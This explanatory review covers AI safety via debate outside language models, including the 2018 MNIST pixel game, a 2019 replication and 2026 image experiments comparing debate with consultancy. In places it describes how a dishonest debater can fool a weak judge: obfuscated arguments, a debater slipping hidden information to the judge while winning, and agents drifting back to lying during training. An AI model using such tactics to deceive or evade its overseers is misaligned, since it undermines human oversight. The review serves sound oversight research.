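# Debate-style AI systems outside language models: what the experiments found

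## What a debate game is and how it can be tested without language

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people checking their work. Two AI systems defend competing answers to a question before a judge weaker than either of them, and the judge's verdict decides which system earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to get a dependable training signal from a supervisor who cannot evaluate the whole output directly. The need has grown since then. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points to autonomous agents whose full output even an expert would struggle to judge, and still lists debate among the main approaches.

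Irving and colleagues wanted debates in natural language. Dialogue systems in 2018 could not argue well enough, so the agents in the early experiments instead revealed pixels of a picture, facts from a database or sentences from a text, and the judge decided from those alone. These games are crude substitutes for an argument, but the experimenter knows the right answer, controls exactly how much the judge sees, and in the smallest games can come close to computing the best move for each side.

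### The game and its central claim

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a human supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks. Others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, are beyond the person's ability to perform but easy to judge by watching. In still harder tasks, the finished answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out flaws, but its criticisms may also be flawed, so they need criticism too, and this process has no natural stopping point. In debate, two agents continue the process by taking turns.

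Both agents see the question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then alternate short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum: one agent gains exactly what the other loses, so neither benefits from letting the other's mistake pass. Both agents can be copies of one network that plays against itself, the method behind the strongest Go programs. After training, the system can answer without a debate. The hope is that its answer will be true because agents kept losing when they lied during training.

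Debate depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. Each reply points out a flaw in the previous one, until the debate reaches a point the judge can settle without hearing every merit of both places. If a false answer always has a flaw that the opponent can expose in this way, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treat whether this condition holds as an empirical question, and the answer may differ between settings.

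They also admit that training a powerful system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. But they argue that the obvious fix, letting both agents earn reward for being honest together, makes things worse. Nobody has a prior definition of honesty to check the agents against, so the agents could settle on the same lie.

### What the complexity argument assumes

The theoretical case for debate is an analogy with computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. The analogy replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm H, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If H answers the question q alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If an agent supplies a solution x and H only checks it, together they can solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If an opponent can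 then reply with y, the first agent must find an x that survives every possible y, in symbols ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and debate can solve problems one level above NP. If the number of alternating moves can grow with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited to some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation runs.

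Counting prime numbers shows how the alternation helps. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below a million, and the judge can test one number but not a million. The first agent states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and the opponent names that half. The first agent then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty halvings, one number is left, and the judge tests it. The judge's only other work is some addition and subtraction. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for a class of problems closely related to PSPACE, the number of bits of the debate that the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

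The result rests on two doubtful assumptions. One is that both agents play perfectly. As *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) points out, the original definition limits the judge's running time but not the debaters'. Real debaters have limited computation, so a lie can go unexposed. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a particularly difficult case, the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest agent splits its case into many sub-claims of which only one is false, and neither agent can feasibly find out which. Primes again provide an example. A fast test can show that a huge number is not prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. An opponent may therefore know that the claim "this number has no factors" is false and still be unable to say in which range a factor lies. The protocol in that paper aims to remove the advantage of using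 such arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) still calls it unclear whether debate will work between agents with limited computation.

The other assumption is that the judge has little time but never makes a mistake. People evaluate arguments partly by whether they already believe the conclusion, and Irving and colleagues list this "belief bias" first among their reasons to worry. An experiment can at least record what the judge believes beforehand. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) has the judge pick one of two statements and give a confidence from 0 to 100 before any argument begins.

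### Seeing more in place of thinking better

A proper test of debate needs debaters that outperform their judge, which was hard to arrange in 2018 because most AI systems were weaker than people. Irving and colleagues instead gave the agents information that the judge could not see and limited how much of it they could reveal. They wrote that "we replace 'thinks better' with 'knows more'", which with images means that the agents see more than the judge. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post that accompanied the paper, explains that the full image stands for information beyond human scale and each revealed pixel stands for one point in a discussion.

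The revealed items have to be genuine, because two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. An agent in a pixel game can therefore choose misleading pixels but cannot forge them. It can be dishonest only in the label it defends and the pixels it selects.

This substitution limits what the experiment can show. The prime-counting debate works because one agent makes a large claim and the other can challenge part of it. Revealing a pixel involves no such claim, so the opponent has nothing to break down. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled such evidence-only games mathematically and flagged this as a serious limitation, since they consider high-level claims that bind a debater critical to the success of debate. A good result with pixels supports the hunch that the truth tends to have better evidence on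 its side, but it gives hardly any support to the PSPACE argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, raise a similar objection to debates over texts that only the debaters can read. They argue that a future system will also reason better than its overseer, so the gap between debater and judge in an experiment should not come from hidden information alone. Some evidence supports this concern. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate has improved accuracy where debaters held information that the judge lacked, but the gain had not carried over to set-ups with little or no such gap.

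Every evidence game needs an evidence budget, the number of pixels, image cells, database paths or sentences that the judge may see. Many also use precommitment, a rule that a debater must name its answer before any evidence appears and may not change it. In a game about a handwritten 5, a precommitted liar must pick one wrong digit, such as 6, and keep to it. Without the rule, the liar in the 2018 game won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could switch during the game to whichever one was easiest to support with the pixels.

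Testing debate also requires a baseline. Randomly chosen evidence is a weak one, because nobody proposes to supervise AI that way. A stronger one is consultancy, in which a single agent picks an answer and the evidence for it, with no opponent. The name comes from Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, who wanted a worst-case stand-in for training on human feedback, where a system may learn merely to sound truthful if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones. In their experiments, however, the consultant was assigned its answer, which was wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues added an "open" version, in which the consultant argues for whatever answer the same model gives when asked the question directly.

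Three measures of success in debate experiments are easy to confuse. The honest win rate is the share of debates won by the debater with the true answer. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's final answer is correct. Selection accuracy is how often the first agent chooses to defend a correct answer. It is closest to what Irving and colleagues wanted, since users of a trained system would see only its answer. An experiment that assigns the roles of honest player and liar has no selection accuracy, but its win rate can still help predict what an agent would choose. If the honest player beats every liar, an agent trained to play well would choose to be honest. The best-known figures from 2018 compare two different measures. The judge accuracy was 59.4% on handwritten digits when the judge saw six random pixels, and the honest win rate was 88.9% in debates with the same pixel budget.

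### A judge that adds up evidence

A made-up example shows how much depends on the way the evidence is spread. Six items bear on a question, each with a positive weight if it favours the truth and a negative weight if it favours a falsehood. The judge starts out neutral, sees two items and adds their weights, then chooses the truth if the total is positive and the falsehood if it is negative.

| | +4, +1, +1, +1, −3, −3 | +2, +2, +2, +2, −1, −5 |
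|---|---|---|
| All six items | +1 | +2 |
| Best pair for the truth | +5 | +4 |
| Best pair for the falsehood | −6 | −6 |
| Debate, one item from each side | +1 | −3 |
| Random pairs that favour the truth | 8 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

In the left-hand column, a consultant who wants whichever answer is easiest to argue for will defend the falsehood, because it can score 6 points for the falsehood and only 5 for the truth. In a debate, the honest agent plays +4, the liar plays −3, and the truth wins by a point. The honest agent stops the liar simply by using up half of the budget, since the liar needed both of its strong items to win.

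The judge's accuracy under consultancy here depends on who picks the answer the consultant defends. The consultant just described misleads the judge every time. When the answer is assigned, as in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge believes whichever side it hears and is right half the time. When an open consultant knows the truth and argues for it, the judge is right every time. A claim that debate beats consultancy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of consultancy was used.

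In the right-hand column the truth has a bigger overall lead, but that lead is spread over four middling items, while the falsehood has one striking item. The consultant can again make a stronger case for the falsehood, 6 against 4. This time the debate also fails, at 2 − 5 = −3, and the judge would have done better with two items chosen at random. With two items from each side the total is still negative, at 4 − 6 = −2. The truth wins only with three items from each side, because the liar then runs out of evidence for the falsehood and has to reveal a +2.

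Kovařík and Carey work out the general case. If the pieces of evidence are independent, a judge that updates by Bayes' rule adds them up in this way, provided it measures belief in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false). Each side does best to play its strongest items, and the order of play makes no difference. The judge's error is then the difference between the total points each side has left unplayed. In the left-hand column, both sides still hold 3 points, so the error is zero and the judge reaches the same total as it would from all six items. In the right-hand column, the honest agent holds 6 points and the liar 1, so the judge is off by 5 points, at −3 instead of +2.

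The judge in their model is naive, in that it treats the items as if they had turned up by chance and ignores that somebody picked them. The judge in the 2018 digit game had the same limitation, because Irving and colleagues trained it on random pixels and then left it unchanged. A judge trained on evidence from the game itself might learn to give less weight to a suspiciously one-sided pair.

Debate is also easier when each piece of evidence adds separately to the case for an answer than when the answer depends on several facts together. Suppose a judge must decide whether four switches are all on, which they are, and each side may reveal two items. The honest agent reveals two of the switches, and the liar reveals something irrelevant. If the judge began by thinking each switch equally likely to be on or off, it now gives the true answer a probability of one in four. Kovařík and Carey prove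 that debate in their model finds the truth when the answer depends on no more items than one side can reveal. With one more item, the error can reach the maximum possible in the worst case.

### Four questions for the experiments

An experiment on debate can bear on four separate questions, and success on one does not settle the others.

The simplest question is whether the truth wins. Pixel games with computed play measure this by the honest player's win rate, as do games in which people argue over a picture that the judge cannot see. The win rate is not very informative unless both sides play well, because beating a clumsy liar provides little evidence about the central claim.

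Testing whether debate beats consultancy requires a further condition, in which a lone agent has the same evidence budget. The 2018 digit game had no such condition, but controlled image experiments from 2026 do, as do the text studies by Michael and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues. Even this control may be too easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues say their consultant is probably a weak baseline because it has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and they would have liked debate to clearly outperform a judge that answers without help.

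Arguments most need to reflect real reasons when debate is used to explain a model. If two agents argue over why an image classifier chose a label, their arguments can have nothing to do with how the classifier chose it, even if the label is right. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what the model relies on. *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* (2022) aims for faithfulness by building arguments from the classifier's own internal features, though some of those features may mean nothing to a person.

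A looser version of the problem affects debates with correct verdicts. An honest agent with four +2 items does equally well by playing any of them, so it can choose among them for some other purpose. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse this freedom in a formal debate protocol. They show that a debater can slip the judge information about an unrelated matter while still winning often enough, and that the total information leaked can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if each round reveals very little.

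Irving and colleagues started by asking whether debate can train a system, which is the hardest question to test by experiment. A program can search for good moves against a fixed judge without learning anything, but a training study has to show that learning leads to strong play and that strong play is honest. Some systems train their debaters, including one that checks facts in knowledge graphs (databases of facts stored as subject, relation and object). Its developers measured it on standard benchmarks. A good benchmark score shows that the whole system works, but not how much the competition between debaters contributes.

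Most public experiments do not involve training. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate empirically, notes that they mostly test whether debate helps a judge reach better verdicts. Kenton and colleagues prompted their models rather than training them, and describe their results as only a proxy for training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to training by testing whether debate gives a weak judge better reward labels than consultancy or seeing only the answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of all work on scalable oversight. Irving and colleagues had already described a failure that would show up only in training, in which two agents learn to be honest, stop practising how to catch lies because there are none to catch, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

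## The pixel game on handwritten digits: computed play against a fixed judge

The first experiment on debate used MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits that has long been a standard first exercise in image classification. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, with a white digit on a black background. Irving and colleagues called the work "quite preliminary" in their blog post, but its two main results have since been widely cited, and what they measure is easy to misstate.

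### The judge and the rules

Irving and colleagues first trained the judge by ordinary supervised learning on labelled digits. They used a small convolutional network (a type that scans a picture for local patterns) from a TensorFlow beginners' tutorial and changed only its input. For each training picture, a program picked six non-black pixels at random and gave the network two grids, one marking their positions and one giving their brightness. They trained a second judge in the same way on four pixels. On test pictures, again with random pixels, the six-pixel judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%, compared with about 10% for blind guessing.

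The experimenters then froze the judge. Continuing to train it during the debates would have required the right answer to each one, which a real overseer does not have.

One debater is assigned the true digit to defend and the other a false one. Both state their digits, then take turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until each has revealed three in the longer game or two in the shorter one. The judge gives every digit from 0 to 9 a score, called a logit, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins, regardless of the other eight scores. In one game illustrated in the blog post, the picture shows a 5 and the liar says it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 would share. The honest debater reveals pixels at the top right, where most 6s have no ink, and the judge gives 5 the higher score.

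Without precommitment, the liar names no digit and wins if the highest of all ten scores belongs to any wrong one.

### How the program found its moves

Neither debater learned anything. A program worked out each move by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a game by sampling many possible continuations and spends more of its samples on the moves that look promising. Before every reveal it ran 10,000 of these samples, or rollouts, and each one ended in a set of pixels that the frozen judge scored. To decide what to try next, the search used a formula from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which gives move *a* in position *s* an exploration bonus of

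P × √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here N(s,a) is the number of times the search has already tried the move, so the bonus is large for a rarely tried move and shrinks as the search tries it more. In AlphaGo Zero, a trained network supplies P and directs the search towards likely moves. The pixel game has no such network, so P is one divided by the number of non-black pixels, the same for every pixel. After the last rollout, the program plays the move it has visited most.

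The search ran directly on the test pictures with full access to the judge, so Irving and colleagues describe it as the limiting case of debaters that apply what they learned to new pictures without error. It was still some way from perfect play. A typical digit has around 150 non-black pixels, so a game of six reveals has more than ten trillion possible sequences. Ten thousand rollouts are enough to try every possible last move dozens of times, but not enough to cover the last two moves, which have about 21,000 possible sequences.

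For the precommitted game, the program played nine games on each picture, one for each wrong digit, and the liar won the picture if any of the nine lies succeeded. Because the search is partly random, this gave the liar nine chances to win by luck. To reduce this effect, the experimenters averaged three games with different random seeds for each lie. The averaging raised the honest win rate only slightly, from 87.7% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 83.8% to 85.2% with four.

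### What the 88.9% is compared with

| Pixels | Who moves first | Judge accuracy on random pixels | Honest win rate, no precommitment | Honest win rate, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Mean of both | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
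| 6 | Mean of both | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the paper's abstract, Irving and colleagues say debate boosted the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the 59.4% comes from a judge choosing among ten digits, while in the precommitted game the judge compares only two, one of which the experimenters always made the true digit. The honest debater can therefore win even when the judge would have picked the wrong digit from all ten. If the true digit is 5 and the other debater claims 6, the revealed pixels might make 3 the top-scoring digit overall, and the honest debater would still win as long as 5 scored higher than 6.

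The honest debater has to beat nine separate lies on each picture, so chance alone would not give it a 50% win rate. Suppose all nine games on a picture used the same six random pixels. The true digit would then beat every rival exactly when it had the highest of the ten scores, so the honest win rate would equal the 59.4% baseline, which makes the two figures comparable. In the real games, the pixels can change from one lie to the next. If the true digit is a 5, the honest debater can pick pixels that distinguish it from an 8 in one game and pixels that distinguish it from a 6 in another, so no single set of six has to rule out all nine lies.

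The column without precommitment gives a closer comparison. There the judge chooses among all ten digits and the honest debater wins exactly when the judge is right, so the honest win rate equals the judge's accuracy. Debate raises the six-pixel judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 74.4% and the four-pixel judge's from 48.2% to 59.7%. These gains of 15 and 11.5 points are about half and a third of the headline gains, respectively. With four pixels and the honest debater moving first, the gain is less than three points, but accuracy still improves even though the dishonest debater chooses half of the pixels.

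Irving and colleagues include the uncommitted game mainly for illustration and regard the precommitted one as truer to the method. They argue that a debate can be short only because it covers a single line of argument out of a huge number, and that a liar who must declare its line in advance leaves fewer lines to cover. An uncommitted liar makes the honest debater defend against nine lies with the same two or three pixels. Precommitment helped the honest debater by 14.5 points with six pixels and by 25.5 with four, where it had fewer pixels to defend against all the lies at once.

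The more serious gap is that the 2018 experiment had no consultant condition, in which a single player presents evidence without an opponent. Half the pixels in every game came from a search for the most convincing evidence for the truth, and three well-chosen pixels may help the judge more than six random ones even without an opponent. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of having an opponent from the benefit of carefully chosen evidence. A 2026 follow-up, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, adds a consultant condition.

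*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda published later in 2018, largely repeats the headline result. It describes the debaters as boosting the accuracy of a classifier that sees only a few pixels, and calls the experiments promising. It also raises the question of whether telling the truth remains easier than lying outside "domains of easily fact-checkable statements". The pixel game cannot help answer that question, because its debaters cannot falsify pixels.

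### Which lies succeed

When the judge is given random pixels, its mistakes are scattered over the digits without much pattern. In the precommitted game, the successful lies concentrate on 8 and 9. A 5 is particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9.

Irving and colleagues say the likely cause is the rule that debaters may reveal only non-black pixels. If you write an 8 over a 5, most of the strokes of the 5 fall on or near those of the 8. The two digits differ where the 8 closes its loops and the 5 leaves a gap. A 4 with an open top differs from a 9 in much the same way. The honest debater can't reveal the gap because its pixels are black, so it can't use some of the best evidence against an 8. Irving and colleagues report no games with black pixels allowed.

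Other lies may have worked because of the network rather than the digits. Small deliberate changes to a picture can greatly change a convolutional network's verdict, and a tree search with full access to the judge is good at finding them. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) encountered this problem in *Decision-Relevant Predictions* when they reused the MNIST set-up for a related game in which agents reveal pixels without arguing for a digit. One agent reveals a set of pixels, black ones included, and the next may extend or replace it. Each agent gets a higher reward for a smaller set, gains if its additions shift the judge's verdict appreciably, and loses if the next agent's additions do. The agents in this game are trained networks. After training, they revealed 34.9 pixels on average, from which the judge identified the digit correctly more than 98.5% of the time. A single digit typically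 needed at least 30 pixels, and the 2018 judge saw at most a fifth of that number.

To make the judge more robust, Hudson and colleagues built it as one network made of three sub-networks and, during training, added extra pixels chosen to lower its confidence in the correct digit. Using pictures shrunk to half size, they compared training with and without these hostile pixels. Accuracy on the revealed pixels was 94.5% with them and 96.8% without, a difference within the margin of error. But the judge trained with hostile pixels was much harder to sway with further evidence. A search that revealed more of the same picture failed to overturn its verdict in 77.5% of cases, compared with 33.5% for the judge trained without them.

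A judge can therefore do well on the evidence it sees and still be easily swayed by true pixels chosen to sway it. The 2018 judge had no hardening against this. With six pixels, the liar won on 11.1% of the pictures, and some of those wins may reflect the quirks of a small network more than any resemblance between digits. Some of the honest wins may too, since the honest side's search also exploited whatever raised the correct digit's score. Irving and colleagues suggest that a picture is more likely to contain convincing pixels for the truth than for a lie. That is plausible, but win rates against this judge are only indirect evidence for it.

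### Weaker and stronger debaters

In 2019 a team at the third AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small groups do safety research, rebuilt the game and got win rates close to the original ones. The team used plain Monte Carlo tree search, without the AlphaGo Zero formula. It varied the number of pixels (4, 6 or 10) and the strength of the search, from debaters that revealed pixels at random to those with 100,000 rollouts per move. It also tried Fashion-MNIST, a set of images in the same format that shows clothes and shoes instead of digits.

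More pixels helped the honest debater. Its win rates were somewhat lower on Fashion-MNIST, which the team attributed mostly to the size of the game. Clothes fill more of the picture than digits do, so the search must cover many more moves.

The runs with strong search matter most for debate as an oversight method, but their results are the least certain because strong search takes so much compute that the team tested fewer pictures. The team used 10,000 pictures for random play, 4,000 for 100 rollouts, 400 for 1,000 rollouts, and only 100 each for 10,000 and 100,000 rollouts. If the true win rate is 75%, sampling error alone gives a margin of about one point either way with 10,000 pictures, four points with 400, and more than eight with 100. The honest win rate dropped between 10,000 and 100,000 rollouts, and the team suggested that the small samples might be the cause. Extra search might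 also help a strong liar more than a strong honest debater, but 100 pictures are too few to tell.

In the 2018 results, the honest debater always did better when it moved second. Irving and colleagues point out that some advantage from moving second is built into the game. If the first player has a winning plan, the second player can follow the same plan by ignoring the opponent's latest pixel on every turn, but the first player can't copy a plan that depends on seeing a move not yet made. In the replication, the advantage was massive for weak searchers and mostly disappeared for strong ones. The replication team conjectures that the player who moves last benefits from having fewer moves to search, since a weak search copes much better with one remaining move than with several, and that the chance to reply matters little.

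That would fit the adding-up model of the previous section, in which the order of play makes no difference, but it fits the 2018 figures less well. With 10,000 rollouts and no precommitment, the honest debater gained 14 points from moving second in the six-pixel game and 17 in the four-pixel game. With precommitment it gained about three. The two experiments used different versions of the search, and with 100 pictures per condition a gap of ten points could appear or vanish by chance, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the game and how much from the search.

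Kovařík and Carey treat a large gap of this kind as a warning sign. In their model, the debaters argue about a quantity, such as a probability, and the judge ends the debate with an estimate. Suppose that under the best play the judge ends at 50% if one side starts and at 90% if the other does. The two estimates are 40 points apart, so at least one must be off by 20 points or more. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if reversing the order changes the debaters' payoffs a great deal, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The 2018 figures are consistent with this, since the order effects were largest in the games where the honest debater did worst.

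The test works in only one direction. In the previous section's example of a falsehood with one striking item, the falsehood wins no matter who starts. But an overseer could run the test without knowing the answer, which is useful because an overseer who doesn't know which debater is honest cannot arrange for the honest one to speak last. Irving and colleagues suggest playing each debate twice with the order swapped and judging the two games together.

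### When the truth is the best answer to defend

All of these win rates depend on the experimenter assigning the true answer to a debater. A debater that chooses its own answer will defend whichever one is most likely to win, and the AI Safety Camp team used this to define the property it wanted from debate.

For each pair of possible answers A₁ and A₂ to a question, v(A₁, A₂) is the payoff the first debater can expect when it defends A₁ against A₂. These payoffs form a table, and choosing an answer becomes a game in which one debater picks a row and the other a column. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a pair of choices, possibly random, that neither debater can improve on by changing only its own choice. The team calls a debate about a question truth-promoting if the only equilibrium is for both debaters to choose the true answer. Where there are several equilibria, or random ones, the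 team uses a graded measure called the truth-promotion likelihood, which is the probability that a debater picks the true answer when the equilibrium itself is drawn at random.

A simpler measure, how often the truth beats a randomly chosen wrong answer, doesn't show whether the truth is the best answer to defend. The truth could win 99.9% of such debates while one particular falsehood beats it and wins more debates than the truth does. The truth could also win only 51% and still be the best choice, if every other answer does worse.

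The definition distinguishes two kinds of picture that the honest win rate counts equally as losses. Suppose a picture shows a 4, and 4 beats every digit except 9, which beats it. If 9 also beats all the others, both debaters will choose 9, the wrong answer. If instead 9 loses to 8, and 8 beats everything except 4, then 4 beats 8, 8 beats 9 and 9 beats 4, as in rock-paper-scissors. At equilibrium, each debater chooses each of these three digits a third of the time.

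On pictures where the truth beats all nine lies, no debater could do better than to defend the truth, so the definition and the win rate agree. This allows a rough translation of the 2018 win rates into truth-promotion rates. With perfect play, an honest debater that wins when moving first would also win when moving second, so the precommitted six-pixel game would be truth-promoting on at least the 87.4% of pictures that the honest debater won when moving first. The result on the rest depends on how the lies fare against one another, which nobody measured in 2018 and the AI Safety Camp team did not measure either. The team warned that the average win rate is not an accurate estimate of the truth-promotion likelihood, but left a proper measurement for later because of the computation required. With ten digits, there are 45 pairs of answers to play out on every picture instead of nine.

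Kovařík and Carey later extended the definition to answers that can be partly right. They measure how far an answer deviates from the truth and call a debate ε-truth-promoting if no equilibrium leads to an outcome that deviates by more than ε.

### A classifier that learned from debates

The same team also built a system that learns from the results of debates, which the 2018 experiment had left out. A neural network takes the whole picture and predicts the digit. The program then runs a debate in which one side defends that prediction and an uncommitted opponent tries to make the six-pixel judge prefer any other digit. If the prediction wins, the program adjusts the network towards it; otherwise, the network stays the same. The true label is not used in this loop.

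Training was stable, and the finished classifier was considerably more accurate than the honest win rate in the debates it had learned from. The team thought some of the errors probably cancelled out. If the guess "5" wins 65% of its debates on pictures of a 5 and no wrong guess wins more than 10%, training pushes the network towards "5" far more strongly than towards any other digit. Once the network has learned the general pattern, it will output "5" nearly every time, rather than 65% of the time. This works only while the judge's errors are scattered. If a certain style of 4 repeatedly loses to 9, the network will learn to classify it as a 9.

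The prototype is a weaker test of debate than it first appears. The judge had learned from true labels, so those labels reached the classifier indirectly, through a judge that could see six pixels at a time. The debaters also used only 100 rollouts per move to save computing time. Based on its own curves for search strength, the team conceded that training with such debaters probably works about as well as training on debates with random moves. The classifier may therefore have learned from a judge with a poor view of each picture, with little help from the arguments. The team expected stronger debaters to produce a significantly better classifier but lacked the computing power to train with them.

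## Debate against one-sided advice: controlled image experiments of 2026

The 2026 follow-up shrinks the pixel game enough for a program to solve it exactly, and lets the first debater choose which answer to defend. It also adds a consultant who can use as much evidence as the two debaters combined.

### A picture cut into 36 cells

The experimenters shrink each picture and divide it into 36 cells. The judge, again a small convolutional network, sees four of them. Each picture has 58,905 possible sets of four cells, few enough for a program to compute the judge's verdict on every one.

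The consultant names a label and reveals the four cells that make the judge most confident in it. In the debate, the first debater names a label and each side then reveals two cells, either as pairs (the two-turn game) or one at a time in alternation (the four-turn game). In the basic version, the opponent defends nothing and simply tries to make the judge's confidence in the first debater's label as low as possible. If p(c | M) is the probability that the judge gives to label c after seeing the cells M, the agents name these labels:

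Consultant: the c with the highest max_M p(c | M)

First debater, two-turn game: the c with the highest max_a min_b p(c | a ∪ b)

Here *a* is the first debater's pair of cells and *b* is the opponent's. The first debater has 630 possible pairs and the opponent has 561 replies to each, so the program checks 353,430 combinations for each of the ten labels. It then picks the label that holds up best against the most damaging reply.

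Nobody assigns the first debater a true or false label, so the experiment measures selection accuracy directly. *An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate*, posted earlier in 2026, reports a first version of the experiment. Its author would use debate only in training, because an opponent kept afterwards as a filter might cause honest work to be rejected. The author also prefers an opponent that only criticises, because in the theoretical argument one side offers a solution and the other looks for its flaw. On MNIST, selection accuracy in the first version was 95.0% in the four-turn debate, 94.8% in the two-turn debate and 89.8% in consultancy. The author took this five-point lead as validating the basic set-up. The follow-up lets us see where the lead comes from.

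It uses MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each dataset comes in a raw version and a "whitened" one. Whitening gives every class the same average picture and removes the correlations between pixels within each class. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values then does no better than guessing, so the judge has to rely on more complicated patterns.

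| Pictures | Whole picture | Four best cells | Four random cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| MNIST, whitened | 99.7% | 99.7% | 58.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.5% | 90.5% | 66.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 97.0% | 96.8% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 70.2% | 39.3% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 69.6% | 67.4% | 31.0% |

The first column gives the accuracy of a second network that is given the whole picture. The "four best cells" are the ones that make the judge most confident in that network's label. With those cells the judge is almost as accurate as the second network, so a protocol has room to improve on random cells by 24 to 42 points. The whitened pictures are somewhat artificial because each class gets its own transform, so whitening needs the true label and may leave a trace of it in the picture. That could explain why whitened clothes are easier to classify than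 raw ones when the whole picture is visible.

### Agents of adjustable strength

Exact play shows what the strongest possible agents would do. To see how the results change as agents approach that strength, the experimenters use quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed as a safer alternative to agents that maximise. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do, ranks them by how well they serve its goal, and picks at random from the top few per cent. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an agent that picks from the top 10% can raise the probability of any action at most tenfold, so on average it does at most ten times as much harm as acting from the trusted distribution would, however harm is measured. This guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is, and Taylor found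 that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The experimenters prove nothing about quantilizers in debate and use them only to vary the agents' strength.

In the image game, the trusted distribution is a random choice of cells. For each label, the consultant ranks all 58,905 views by the judge's confidence in that label and averages the best *k* of them. It names the label with the highest average and shows the judge one of those *k* views at random. With *k* = 1 it is a pure maximiser. A made-up picture of a 4 with only five possible views shows how a larger *k* can make it more honest:

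| | Judge's confidence in each of the five views | Best view | Mean of best two | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 4 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Label 9 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

The strongest consultant's answer is 9, because one unusual view makes the judge almost certain that the answer is 9. If the consultant has to average over two views, its answer is 4.

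At the weakest setting, the "zero-strength" consultant selects no evidence, but it chooses its label by averaging the judge's predictions over all 58,905 views. On MNIST it names the right digit 93.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the judge from a single random view. The experimenters randomise only the cells, because an agent that also picked its label at random would be right about one time in ten.

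In debate, each side ranks its available moves by how well the rest of the game would go for it and picks at random from the top *k*. The ranking accounts exactly for how randomly every player will move later, so these agents are an odd model of a weak human debater. However, the experimenters can weaken either side separately, and when *k* is at its maximum, debate and consultancy become the same averaging agent.

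### Strong agents against a frozen judge

For these runs the experimenters trained the judge on random cells and then froze it, as in 2018. The table gives selection accuracy over all 10,000 test pictures, with both debaters and the consultant at full strength.

| Pictures | Averaging over all views | Consultancy | Two-turn debate | Four-turn debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
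| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 40.3% |

As the consultant gets stronger, its label becomes less reliable on every set of images. The total drop ranges from 3.1 points on raw MNIST to 22.8 points on whitened MNIST. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, the judge is right 50.6% of the time with the strongest consultant, compared with 55.6% with four random cells.

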